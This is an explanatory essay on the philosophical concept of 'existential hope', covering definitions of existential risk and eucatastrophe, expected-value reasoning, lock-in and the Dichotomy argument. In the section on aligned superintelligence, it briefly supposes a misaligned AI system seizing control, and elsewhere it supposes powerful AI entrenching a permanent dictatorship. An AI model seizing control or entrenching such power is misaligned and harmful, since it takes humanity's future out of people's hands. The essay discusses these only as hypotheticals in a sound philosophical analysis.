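# Existential Hope and the Desirable Long-Run Future in AI Strategy

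## What "existential hope" refers to and the ideas it rests on

Existential hope is the chance of something extremely good happening to humanity's long-run future. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, philosophers at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, coined the term in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015). They meant it as the counterpart of existential risk, the chance of a disaster that destroys most of what humanity's future could have held.

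Cotton-Barratt and Ord introduced the term "existential hope" in a four-page report that is mostly about repairing the definition of existential risk. They noticed that their improved definition also works in reverse, because an event can raise the prospects of the future as sharply as a catastrophe lowers them. They called such an event an existential eucatastrophe, and the chance of one an existential hope. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden turn for the better at the end of many fairy tales, combining the Greek *eu-*, "good", with "catastrophe" in its classical sense of a sudden turn.

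The name "existential hope" was hard to choose because English has no ordinary word for the chance of something good, as "risk" is for the chance of something bad. Early drafts used "existential eucatastrophe" throughout, until someone pointed out that few readers know the word and that most would see "catastrophe" in it and assume something bad. "Existential hope" gives roughly the right impression, but a reader in an early online discussion objected that it sounds like the opposite of existential despair. The people who coined the term had not noticed this and decided they could live with it. Readers suggested "existential dream", "existential opportunity" and "existential gain" instead. Years later the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit that had taken up the idea, offered 0.15 ether, a cryptocurrency, in *Re-launching Existentialhope.com* for a better word than "eucatastrophe".

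### Existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. Under his later and best-known definition, a risk is existential if it threatens to wipe out intelligent life from Earth too early, or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction" of that life's chances of developing well. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* presents this definition alongside the original.

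Extinction is the plainest case of existential catastrophe, but the second half of Bostrom's sentence also covers futures in which humanity survives but achieves very little. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives three examples. A nuclear war or pandemic leaves a small population at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns. An oppressive regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world. Extreme climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing extinction any closer. Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint that "existential" is an odd word for such cases, since nothing obviously ceases to exist. She considers the reply that a flourishing future fails to exist, which suits the idea of existential hope rather well.

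An existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, which is the event itself. Writers often confuse the two. For example, Convergence Analysis quotes a paper on pandemics that gives the odds of an outbreak "causing an existential risk". Similarly, existential hope is the chance of a eucatastrophe.

### Expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord measure both kinds of event by expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a good future is worth 100, a bad one is worth 0, and the chance of the good one is 60 per cent. The expected value of the future is then 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60. If a dictatorship takes over the world and leaves only a 10 per cent chance of reaching the good future, expected value falls to 10, even if nobody has died and the good future is still possible. If people later overthrow the regime and restore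 the old odds, expected value returns to 60.

The takeover in this example is an existential catastrophe, and the overthrow is an existential eucatastrophe. While the regime lasts, the chance of overthrowing it is an existential hope. The formal definitions address how large the change must be and whose probabilities count. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that the Earth has probably already seen at least one eucatastrophe, the origin of life, which may have made the planet's future far more valuable.

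"Value" here means whatever people care about and want. In the LessWrong discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, one of its authors called this definition deliberately subjective. A sceptical reader objected that, for Christians, irrefutable proof that their religion was based on a hoax would then have to count as an existential catastrophe. The objection does not defeat the definition, but it does show how much depends on what people value. Even two people who agree about every probability can disagree about whether a given prospect is a hope.

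### Why the far future gets so much weight

These ideas matter much only if the long-run future counts for a lot, and the usual argument that it does is about scale. If humanity lasts, the people alive today are a small fraction of all who will ever live, and Greaves adds that humans are the only species on Earth with a remotely realistic prospect of settling anywhere else. According to totalism, the goodness of a state of affairs is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. On this view, a future with enormous numbers of good lives outweighs almost everything else, so even a tiny increase in its probability is worth a great deal. People who prioritize the long-run future for reasons like these call themselves longtermists.

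Many philosophers reject at least one of these steps. Some hold that what matters is how things go for particular people, which makes it less clear that the absence of future people is a loss. Others put far more weight on preventing suffering than on adding happiness. Still others think humans harm other animals so much that an early end to humanity would be an improvement. Greaves argues that even people who doubt that extinction would be so bad will probably want a concept that covers permanent worldwide tyranny. Similarly, a person who sees no value in making the future more populous can still hope that the people who do live in it live well.

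An interest in the far future does not commit anyone to sacrificing the present for it. In *Introducing Better Futures*, the opening essay of a series on improving the long-run future, MacAskill (2025) says his argument does not require consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an act right or wrong. He thinks special obligations to people alive now still count, and that they generally favour preventing near-term catastrophe.

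### Superintelligence and lock-in

Much of the recent writing in this area is about artificial intelligence, particularly superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill writes that many of the world's biggest companies are racing to build it. He thinks the printing press and the steam engine are too small as comparisons, and compares it instead to the evolution of *Homo sapiens*, or of life itself. That would make the change similar in size, though not necessarily in benefit, to Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example of a past eucatastrophe. MacAskill sees little reason to expect that market and geopolitical pressures alone will produce a result anywhere near as good as it could be.

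He worries most that people will have to make decisions during this period that could fix the course of the future indefinitely. This is called lock-in, an event that makes certain values, institutions or distributions of power effectively permanent. The worldwide dictatorship is the standard example, but lock-in need not look like a disaster to the people living through it. Ord's examples in *The Precipice* (2020), as quoted by Convergence Analysis, include worlds that lock in a single fundamentalist religion and worlds that never recognise some serious form of injustice. Ord argues that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds what it has achieved so far, simply freezing civilisation in its present state would also be an existential catastrophe. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child suffers nothing at the time, but the long-term result may be terrible.

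Lock-in matters to hope for the same reason. A great improvement remains possible while the future is still open, but a bad lock-in removes most of that chance. Escaping a bad lock-in, or preventing one that looked likely, is about as clear an example of a eucatastrophe as anyone has proposed.

### Three things with one name

People now use "existential hope" for at least three different things, and often slide from one to another without noticing.

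In one sense, "existential hope" means the chance of a great improvement, as in the 2015 report. A person can try to increase this chance. In *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause?*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) proposed this to effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good, and suggested more far-sighted government as one way to do it.

"Existential hope" is also used to mean the good future itself. This shift in meaning began at once. In the comments on *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause*, a reader listed "x-dreams" that included worldwide veganism, nearly free electricity, drought-resistant crops and an end to secret bank accounts. These are states of the world the reader would like to see, listed without any indication of how likely they are or how much each would change humanity's long-run prospects. In Quartz's *"Existential Hope" is the website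 the world needs*, Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute similarly groups "eucatastrophe" with utopia and protopia as a motivating vision of the future, whereas Tolkien used the word for a sudden turn.

The term also refers to a hopeful picture of the future, or to a programme that spreads such pictures. The Foresight Institute runs a programme called Existential Hope, whose newsletter, *What if the future could actually be good?*, defines the term as the belief that people can build a future in which humanity flourishes as well as survives. *Existential Hope* (Beard, 2025), by a philosopher who spent a decade at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, is closer to this sense than to the 2015 one. According to Cherry's (2025) review in the Church Times, Beard's hope grows out of courage, curiosity and compassion, and is distinct from cheerfulness and optimism.

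The distinction matters because the three don't always go together. A future can be wonderful and have almost no chance of happening. A picture can move an audience without changing any probability. And a reform of government might raise expected value more than any invention while making a very dull picture. In *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)* (2018), Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Cotton-Barratt and Ord, distinguishes two kinds of hope, borrowing from the philosopher Jayne Waterworth. One can hope for something because there is some idea of how it might come about, as with fixing climate change, or merely because it is not impossible, as with one day resurrecting the dead. Sandberg thinks existential hope can be of the first, better-grounded kind, since people have improved the conditions of human life before.

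### From a short report to a programme

Duettmann turned the idea into a public project in 2018 by launching ExistentialHope.com, which Moore (2018) reports she named after Cotton-Barratt and Ord's paper. The site began as 24 pages of readings, podcasts and suggestions for action, on subjects from life extension to AI. In January 2022, *What would you say gives you a feeling of existential hope* (elte, 2022) described a team redesigning the "long dormant" website. The relaunch added a podcast and prizes. For the first episode, Christine Peterson, a co-founder of Foresight, suggested that bringing a dog back to active life after cryopreservation would inspire existential hope.

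The programme has since grown. Its page, Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope*, lists many podcast interviews and states that the programme supports seven fellows a year. The programme has also published two detailed scenarios of AI futures. Much of the money has come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It recommended $1,000,000 for Foresight in a grant notice titled *Foresight Institute* (2023) and a further $485,000 to expand the Existential Hope programme in a second notice with the same title (2026). The Future of Humanity Institute, where the term began, closed on April 16, 2024 after 19 years. It cited "increasing administrative headwinds" from the university, as quoted in Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

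The main theoretical work now comes from Forethought, a research organisation where MacAskill, formerly a moral philosopher at Oxford, is a senior research fellow. In its *Better Futures* series (August 2025), MacAskill distinguishes Surviving (avoiding near-term catastrophe) from Flourishing (how good the future is if humanity avoids it), and argues that Flourishing deserves about as much attention as Surviving. *Viatopia* (January 2026) proposes aiming for a state of society from which people could find their way to a near-best future.

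The people promoting these ideas are a small, connected group. Ord spoke at *Existential Hope Day*, and he and MacAskill have promoted related ideas together. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two of the *Better Futures* essays with MacAskill, is listed among Foresight's fellows. So when Foresight and Forethought agree that people pay too little attention to good outcomes, their judgements are not entirely independent.

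Foresight asks people to imagine good futures clearly, on the theory that this makes them more likely. MacAskill, however, thinks people should assume that they have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and that committing to a particular vision today would be a great mistake. He also suspects that the utopia most people would describe, a society like today's without its worst flaws, may be only slightly better than the present compared with the best feasible future. If he is right, many of the futures that people now call hopeful fall far short of what they could hope for, which raises the question of what a future must be like to count as a hope.

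## When an event counts as a hope and when as a risk

The 2015 report classifies events, such as the arrival or fall of a regime, by how much each would change humanity's prospects. It does not describe a good future. Cotton-Barratt and Ord reached its definitions by testing older definitions of existential catastrophe on awkward cases, so what counts as a hope depends on choices they made while thinking about risk.

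### From extinction to expected value

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is an event that ends the existence of our descendants. Cotton-Barratt and Ord like this definition because it draws a natural line that everyone understands, and they recommend the phrase "extinction risk" wherever it is adequate. But they think the definition leaves too much out. In their Example A, a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent rebellion, with no chance of escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that agriculture fails for decades and everybody dies. Under the extinction definition, the eruption is the catastrophe, but most of the damage came when the regime took hold, because after that it was only a matter of time before something wiped out humanity.

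Greaves finds this definition faulty even as an account of extinction. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. She also sees no reason to care about *Homo sapiens* as such. If humans evolve into another species, or are replaced by successors with similar intelligence and capacity for well-being, that need not be terrible. Her revised definition therefore refers to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth.

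Vasco Grilo, commenting on Greaves in 2024, argues that if an asteroid killed all humans, another intelligent species would very probably evolve, so the catastrophe would not be existential. He assumes an average wait of 132 million years and a billion more years of habitable Earth, which leaves about a 0.05 per cent chance that no such species appears in time. That figure is only as reliable as the assumed wait, which Grilo derives from the time since the last mass extinction. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, considers it far from certain that a new species would replace humans, or that it would have the qualities people have reason to value.

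Bostrom's own definition includes both premature extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, so it correctly places the catastrophe in Example A at the start of the regime. It also covers less dramatic failures, such as permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never develops its technology to anywhere near the feasible maximum, and "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches that level but can then achieve only a small part of the value that was available. One of his examples of flawed realization is a rich civilisation of machines that lack consciousness, so nobody is there to enjoy the wealth.

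Cotton-Barratt and Ord's Example B poses a problem for this definition. A totalitarian regime again takes over, but this time there is a slight chance that humanity will one day escape. This still seems to be an existential catastrophe, since people should try to avoid it for exactly the same reasons as when escape is impossible. But if humanity does escape and recover, the loss was not permanent, so by Bostrom's wording no existential catastrophe took place. The problem arises because the definition treats potential as something humanity either has or has lost, while a regime like this one leaves humanity with a little.

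Ord's later definition in *The Precipice*, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, settles the problem by stipulation. As Convergence Analysis quotes him, he includes cases where "some remote chance of recovery" is left, and he deliberately keeps the threshold vague. Greaves looks for a more exact meaning of "potential". It might be the value of the best future that is still possible. But almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible (she points out that a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore an extinct humanity), so on this reading potential would hardly ever fall. Nor would it fall in her "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch" case, where a global regime has about a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown. Alternatively, potential might be how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course of action. That reading leaves out the very cases that worry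 people, such as permanent dictatorships, which are disasters precisely because humanity does not follow the best course.

How potential is defined matters even more for hope than for risk. If potential means the best future still open, it can stay level or shrink but never grow, because a future that was impossible yesterday does not become possible today. There would then be no eucatastrophes to hope for. Cotton-Barratt and Ord make a similar point about Bostrom's definition, which compares humanity with the most optimistic future it could reach. Under that definition, every failure to achieve a eucatastrophe is already a catastrophe, so eucatastrophe is not a separate category.

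Defining existential catastrophe in terms of expected value removes these difficulties. Cotton-Barratt and Ord define it as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, and Greaves concludes that a sensible account of "potential" amounts to the same definition. The takeover in Example B is then a catastrophe whether or not anyone later escapes. Losing the remaining chance of escape would be a second catastrophe, because humanity would lose most of the expected value it had left. In the previous section's example, a dictatorship cut expected value from 60 to 10, and losing the last chance of overthrowing it would cut expected value from 10 to 0. The second loss is a fifth the size of the first in absolute terms, but the definition measures the fraction lost, which rises from five-sixths in the first loss to all of it in the second.

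One reader of the Cotton-Barratt and Ord report on LessWrong worried that a small chance of something enormous can dominate an average. Suppose humanity has a 1 per cent chance of a future worth 10,000 and is otherwise headed for one worth 50. An event that rules out the enormous future cuts expected value from about 150 to 50, a loss of two-thirds, although the most likely future has not changed. The reader hesitated to call this a catastrophe. The reply was that Bostrom has such cases in mind, since humanity may have only a small chance of settling the galaxy and that chance may account for much of the expected value. Anyone who accepts the report's definition has to count the event as a catastrophe. How often such cases arise depends on how value is spread over the possible futures, which is also disputed.

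Sandberg raises a more technical problem in a post that appears alongside *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*. If there is no upper limit to how good the future could be, and extremely good outcomes are not rare enough, the average may be infinite or undefined, and "a large fraction" of it then means nothing. He suggests comparing the whole spread of possible outcomes before and after the event. If an event lowers the chance of reaching every level of value, things have got worse, even when neither average exists. This works for clear cases like that one, but it does not rank the many real events that would make some good outcomes more likely and others less likely.

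### The good event and its past examples

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential eucatastrophe as an event that results in "much more expected value after the event than before". Their model case is escape from the regime in Example B, which they describe as a gain that balances the earlier loss. Greaves finds the idea useful for the same reason. If the dictatorship falls, despite the 1 per cent chance of that happening, one can say that a eucatastrophe followed a catastrophe. Given what people knew at the time, preventing the takeover was still worth almost any sacrifice, even though it turned out far less badly than they had reason to expect.

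The historical candidates for a eucatastrophe are all events that might easily not have happened. Besides the origin of life, Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest multicellular life and intelligence, but only to the extent that these were not inevitable. If the chemistry of the early Earth was bound to produce life, the planet's prospects were already excellent before the first cell, which then improved them little. More generally, they count passing any "great filter" as a eucatastrophe, using Robin Hanson's term for a step that is very unlikely but necessary for intelligent life. The chance of a valuable future is tiny before such a step and much larger after it. Greaves adds the industrial revolution, and names the settlement of space, human enhancement and "friendly" advanced AI as possible future cases.

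These definitions use expected value because nobody can tell in advance what an event will lead to. Greaves considers an alternative, which counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it actually causes the loss of most of the future's value. Helping someone across a road could then qualify, because the small delay might change which people are later conceived, and one of them might found a permanent dictatorship a century later. Greaves finds this only "arguably a little strange", since it would not give anyone a reason to stop helping people across roads. But the alternative would make the category useless for planning. It would do the same to the category of hope, because any trivial act might turn out to have been a eucatastrophe.

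Cotton-Barratt makes a similar case for expectations in his post on existential hope as a cause. He compares a eucatastrophe with a "trajectory change", Nick Beckstead's term for a lasting change in the course of the future. People can hardly ever tell when such a change has happened because they do not know what the long-term future would otherwise have been. They can form a much better idea of expectations.

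### Whose future, and how large a change

The 2015 report doesn't specify what total it means by "a large fraction of expected value". If the total includes everything good that will ever happen anywhere, it might include the pleasures of aliens whom humans never meet. Suppose those pleasures are worth a million and humanity's future is worth 100. Human extinction would then destroy only about 0.01% of the total and would hardly count as a loss.

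Greaves measures events against the value of humanity's future, meaning the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. This includes effects on animals that depend on what humans do, but not the welfare of aliens who would be no worse off if humanity disappeared. The definition also sets the scale's zero at immediate, painless extinction. Without a zero point, it would make no sense to speak of a fraction of the future's value.

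Greaves suggests that the fraction should be at least 90 per cent but says that 50 would also be reasonable. She thinks some vagueness is desirable because the idea of an existential catastrophe is vague in the same way. The choice of threshold can still change whether an event counts as a catastrophe. The dictatorship that cut expected value from 60 to 10 destroyed 83 per cent of it, which is enough at the 50 per cent threshold but not at 90. The choice also matters for practical rules. Bostrom's Maxipok, which Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against, is the rule of maximising the chance of an outcome without existential catastrophe, so it depends on the threshold used to define one.

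Greaves counts an event as a eucatastrophe only if it increases the expected value of humanity's future by an amount "comparable to or greater than" what that future was already worth, which means at least roughly doubling it. In a footnote, she credits Ord with noting that the definition could instead require "many times" the existing value, and says it is not clear which version would be more useful.

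On this scale, a loss cannot exceed 100 per cent unless the event leaves the future worse than extinction, but a gain has no upper limit. When the dictatorship reduces expected value from 60 to 10, humanity loses 83 per cent of it, but overthrowing the dictatorship and restoring the value to 60 is a gain of 500 per cent. An event can therefore qualify as a eucatastrophe much more easily when things are going badly.

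Greaves's preferred definition of a catastrophe also requires the loss to be permanent. She imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people in this century, tortures them all and then dies, after which life returns to normal. With enough victims, this would lower expected value as much as human extinction would. But people who study existential risk worry about prospects that stay low for the rest of the future, which doesn't happen in this case. Her definition of a eucatastrophe doesn't require the gain to be permanent, so a vast but brief burst of happiness would qualify even if it had no lasting effect. That is far from what most people mean by hope for the long-run future.

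### Bad news and bad events

An expected value depends on somebody's probabilities, which change as people learn things. Readers noticed the problem this creates as soon as the 2015 report appeared. Suppose astronomers find a large comet on course for the Earth. People's estimate of the expected value of the future collapses that day. But the discovery did not create the danger, and it may be the best thing that could have happened, since people can now try to deflect the comet.

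One of the report's authors replied on LessWrong that Cotton-Barratt and Ord had specified objective probabilities so that finding out about a disaster would not itself count as the disaster. When pressed to define objective probability, he suggested something like an average of the probabilities that many hypothetical observers would assign. A sceptic called this garbage in, garbage out. The author then suggested, more plainly, imagining an outside observer who is well but not perfectly informed.

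Greaves illustrates the problem with a case she calls "Secret lock-in". A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. In fact, powerful AI has made the dictatorship permanent, but only its inner core knows this. Then the rest of humanity finds out. Intuitively, the catastrophe happened when the dictatorship took over, and the discovery only informs people of it. Whether a definition matches this intuition depends on how it includes the event in the calculation.

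The usual way to assess an event is conditioning, which means discarding every possible world in which the event does not happen and scaling up the probabilities of the rest. Suppose people think there is a 10 per cent chance that a regime is permanent, which would make the future worth nothing, and that otherwise the future is worth 80. Expected value is 72. Now suppose they discover proof that the regime is permanent. In nearly all the worlds where this discovery happens, the regime really is permanent, so conditioning on it lowers expected value almost to zero, and the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe.

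Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which keeps every world in the calculation and evaluates what would follow in each if the event happened there. In most worlds the regime is not permanent, and convincing evidence of permanence would be misleading, because finding evidence of a lock-in does not create one. The regime is still 10 per cent likely to be permanent and expected value is still about 72, so the discovery is only bad news. If the news also caused the resistance to give up, imaging would count that damage, because the discovery would have caused it.

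The difference between these methods is familiar from decision theory, particularly from Newcomb's problem, where a person's choice can be strong evidence that a box contains a fortune without causing it to be there. Greaves does not claim that her argument is conclusive. She allows that one could call the discovery a catastrophe without wasting any resources, because there is probably no way to make the discovery less likely without also making good news about the regime less likely.

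When applied to hope, imaging distinguishes good news from good events. If people learned that a regime they thought permanent had been about to collapse all along, they would have good reason to celebrate, but no eucatastrophe would have occurred that day. Sandberg counts discovering facts that greatly expand the size and value of the future among the reasons for hope. On Greaves's account, such a discovery would qualify only through what it enabled people to do. A LessWrong reader asked whether proof that Christianity rested on a hoax would be an existential catastrophe for Christians. The same reasoning implies that the proof itself would not be one, even if something else was.

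Probabilities based on evidence also cause a problem for events that have already happened. Once everyone knows that an event has happened, it is already part of the evidence, so taking it into account again changes nothing. A takeover in 2010 would then not count as a catastrophe when judged by the evidence available in 2023. Greaves proposes using the evidence people had before the event. This works well enough for a takeover but is harder to apply to the origin of life, because nobody existed beforehand to have any evidence. That standard historical example therefore seems to need the well-informed outside observer from the LessWrong discussion.

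Greaves also considers using everyday objective chances, like the one-in-two chance that a coin lands heads, or the chance of nuclear war that President Kennedy put at "somewhere between one out of three and even" during the Cuban Missile Crisis. These would give the right answer in Secret lock-in, because the discovery does not change the chance of recovery. But it is unclear which level of description determines the chances, since physics, psychology and political science may each give a different one. She leans towards evidential probabilities but thinks others might reasonably choose differently.

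### One prospect from three starting points

Cotton-Barratt and Ord present avoiding catastrophes and seeking eucatastrophes as two strategies. Greaves uses a simple model to examine how different they are. Let S be some good state of affairs that may come about. The future is worth far more with S than without it, and even without S it is worth far more than extinction. She argues that unless S is almost certain or almost ruled out, S tends to count as a eucatastrophe and its absence as a catastrophe. Anything that makes S more likely then both increases hope and reduces risk.

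To test this, suppose the future is worth 100 with S, 20 without it and 0 if humanity goes extinct. If the chance of S is 30 per cent, expected value is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44. Expected value rises by 56 to 100 if S comes about, and falls by 24 to 20 if it fails. The table repeats the calculation for other starting chances and gives each change as a percentage of expected value beforehand. Its verdicts use thresholds of a 50 per cent loss for a catastrophe and a 100 per cent gain for a eucatastrophe.

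| Chance of S | Expected value | Change if S happens | Change if S fails | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 | +76 (317%) | −4 (17%) | S is a hope; its failure is not a risk |
| 30% | 44 | +56 (127%) | −24 (55%) | S is a hope and its failure is a risk |
| 90% | 92 | +8 (9%) | −72 (78%) | S is not a hope; its failure is a risk |

S is equally good in every row, but people expect it more in some rows than in others. When S is nearly certain, the expected value of the future already includes it, so its arrival adds almost nothing and its failure would be a large loss. When S is unlikely, its arrival would be a large gain and its failure would change little.

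With these values and thresholds, S is both a hope and a risk only in a fairly narrow range, when its probability is between 25 and 37.5 per cent. At 50 per cent, S adds 40 to an expected value of 60, a gain of 67 per cent, which counts as a eucatastrophe only if 67 per cent is "comparable" to the whole. Greaves's argument for the overlap requires only a change of an "appreciable fraction", a looser test than the one in her definition of a eucatastrophe. If a gain of half the existing value were enough, the range would extend from 25 to about 58 per cent.

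Stricter thresholds can remove a category altogether. If a catastrophe must destroy 90 per cent of expected value, the failure of S never qualifies, because a future without S is still worth a fifth as much as one with it. S can also never add more than four times the existing value, however unlikely it was beforehand. If "many times" means at least three, S counts as a eucatastrophe only in the 5 per cent row, and if it means ten, S doesn't count in any row.

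None of this changes the value of making S more likely. Each extra percentage point of probability adds 0.8 to expected value in every row of the table. Two people who agree about what the possible futures are worth but disagree about the odds may describe the same project differently, one as "reducing existential risk" and the other as "increasing existential hope", but they should value a percentage point equally. They may well disagree about how easy it is to make S more likely, but the labels do not help resolve that disagreement.

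The starting probability is also the number people are least sure of. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom described estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for total existential risk this century as fairly typical, and said they relied heavily on subjective judgement. The LessWrong post *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* argues that a 15 per cent chance of doom or a 2 per cent chance of utopia differs in kind from the chance that a bridge will collapse. If so, people with the same evidence may have no agreed way to decide which row of the table applies, and therefore whether a prospect counts as a hope.

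### Aligned superintelligence

Greaves gives two reasons why increasing hope may not be the same as reducing risk, and both apply to superintelligence. Let S stand for people building superintelligence that is aligned, meaning it reliably pursues the aims they intended.

One reason is that S may already be almost certain, or almost ruled out, as in the outer rows of the table. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* reports Ord's 2020 estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe this century from all causes. Someone who used that figure for the failure of alignment alone would give S a chance of about 83 per cent. With the values used above, failure would then destroy 77 per cent of expected value, while success would add only 15 per cent. This person would count alignment as a risk because success, though very good, is roughly what they already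 expect.

The opposite is true for a pessimist who gives alignment a 5 per cent chance. Success would be a eucatastrophe, while failure would remove only 17 per cent of an already low expected value. Failure would therefore not be a catastrophe, because everyone saw it coming. That sounds perverse, but the pessimist can say that the catastrophe happened earlier, when the odds became so bad. Convergence Analysis reports that Ord treats climate change in much this way, dating the catastrophe to the point of no return even if the damage comes long afterwards.

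The result also depends on how bad failure would be. Greaves's model assumes that a future without S is still far better than extinction. If misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone and leave nothing of value behind, failure is worth 0. It then destroys all the remaining expected value, so it is a catastrophe whatever the starting probability of success. Success is also a eucatastrophe if that probability is 50 per cent or less. People who fear extinction from AI therefore have less reason to separate hope from risk than people who fear a mediocre future.

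Greaves's other reason concerns what counts as an event. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is an event, but never founding one is not, because there is no day on which it happens. One might therefore call space settlement a eucatastrophe without calling its absence a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say the same about a planet where life could have arisen but never did, which they find clearer to describe as a eucatastrophe that failed to happen than as a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

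Superintelligence can fail to turn out well either through a particular event or without one. A misaligned system seizing control would be an event, and a catastrophe if the loss were large enough. If nobody ever builds superintelligence, there may be no particular event to call a catastrophe. Greaves adds, however, that an event can be a catastrophe because it makes a good outcome much less likely. An irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress, one of Ord's examples, would fit this description if the good future depended on the technology. A temporary pause would not, unless it greatly reduced the chance of success later on.

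This second distinction seems less important than the first. It depends on how people naturally use the word "event", and Greaves calls her reading of it natural but not obligatory. Some of the worst outcomes might also come about without any clear event. Convergence Analysis mentions Paul Christiano's account of a world that goes badly wrong with no single moment at which people agree that it has. A great improvement could be just as gradual, although "eucatastrophe", Tolkien's word for a sudden happy turn, would be an odd name for it.

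### Whether preparing for anything is a form of hope

Cotton-Barratt and Ord wrote that some groups were already seeking to increase existential hope by trying to steer towards a world that is "robustly well-prepared" for whatever comes, while others were trying to identify and avert particular threats. When one of them announced the report on LessWrong, he suggested that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of advanced AI, was reducing risk, and that Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was increasing hope. He added that building a safe AI would increase hope too.

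Greaves finds the connection between preparedness and hope "obscure". Preparations could in principle be for dangers or for opportunities. If mainly more dangers lie ahead, preparing for them is an indirect and general way of reducing existential risk. It is odd that the leading example of an organisation devoted to hope has "existential risk" in its name.

Cotton-Barratt had partly conceded the point eight years earlier. He proposed more far-sighted government as a hope, but said the benefit might come from lower existential risk once humanity had reached that state. He also suggested making it normal for society to care about avoiding suffering, which might be valuable because it reduces the chance of enormous suffering later. In both cases, most of the benefit would come from preventing harm.

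These can still be eucatastrophes by the definition, though, which applies whether expected value rises because good things become possible or because bad things become unlikely. Suppose a reform of world government raises the chance of S from 30 to 90 per cent, purely by making later disasters less likely. Expected value rises from 44 to 92. The gain of 48 is larger than the 44 humanity had before, so the reform meets Greaves's test.

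That preserves the claim that general preparedness can increase existential hope, but it weakens the idea of two strategies, because the reform reduces existential risk as directly as anything could. The strategies then differ only in how people look for things to do. One author said in the LessWrong discussion that concentrating on risks might draw too much attention to strategies that address them directly, when it would be better to aim for a good intermediate state. This is a reasonable point about where to direct attention, and it does not require a separate category of event.

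Greaves leaves open whether people could bring about any eucatastrophes with reasonable effort. A LessWrong reader was more doubtful. He thought the main chance to influence the future would come with the creation of AI, and that at that point people should cooperate to keep risk down instead of each trying to bring about their own eucatastrophe.

### Eucatastrophes that leave the world worse off

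These definitions imply that a eucatastrophe can leave the world worse than it once was. In the earlier example, a dictatorship took expected value from 60 to 10. If the war that ends the regime also destroys much of what made a good future likely, expected value might recover only to 30. The gain of 20 is twice the expected value under the regime, so the regime's fall is a eucatastrophe by Greaves's test, even though expected value is still half what it was before the dictatorship.

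It would therefore be a mistake to seek as many eucatastrophes as possible, because someone could do that by repeatedly ruining humanity's prospects and then rescuing them. How high expected value ends up matters more than the number of eucatastrophes. A eucatastrophe is worth having because it raises expected value, but preventing the original takeover would have been better still.

A further inference is that people's reactions to a hopeful scenario can't show whether the future it describes is good. The definitions apply to events, whereas a scenario describes a future or a path to one. If that future is worth 70, learning that humanity was certain to reach it would be very welcome to someone who started from an expected value of 44, but the same future would disappoint someone who started from 92. Cotton-Barratt and Ord left "value" to mean whatever people care about, and Bostrom says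 that calling a future flawed "requires a value judgment". Calling a future hopeful also requires a value judgement, as well as a decision about what to compare it with, because a future can be far better than the present and still achieve only a small part of what humanity could feasibly reach.

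## Whether a future that avoids catastrophe is already close to the best

Many people who want to improve the long-run future assume that humanity, if it survives, will eventually achieve most of what it could. Avoiding catastrophe would then be enough, and there would be little need to think about which good future to aim for. If the assumption is false, humanity could survive and grow rich but still miss most of what was possible.

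In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (January 2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi call the assumption Dichotomy. It concerns the difference that human-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe. Dichotomy holds if the probabilities cluster at or near zero and at some high positive value, with very little in between, and if nothing people do can move the future out of those two clusters. People could then improve the future only by making the high cluster more likely, which is why Bostrom's Maxipok rule depends on Dichotomy.

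Suppose the best future is worth 100 and humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. If Dichotomy holds and futures without catastrophe are worth 97 on average, expected value is about 78. Making it certain that humanity avoids catastrophe would add about 19, while making every future without catastrophe perfect would add about 2. If those futures are instead worth 10 on average, expected value is 8. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would then add 2, and perfecting the futures without catastrophe would add 72.

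MacAskill and Assadi admit that Dichotomy looks implausible at first, since a permanent dictator could presumably run a society of any quality from the worst to the best. But they think there are interesting arguments for it.

### Convergence on the best

Bostrom's own reason was that "many sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track". MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that any civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1 per cent of the possible value will end up achieving 90 per cent. They compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. Similarly, a society that passes some ethical threshold might keep improving until it is close to ideal.

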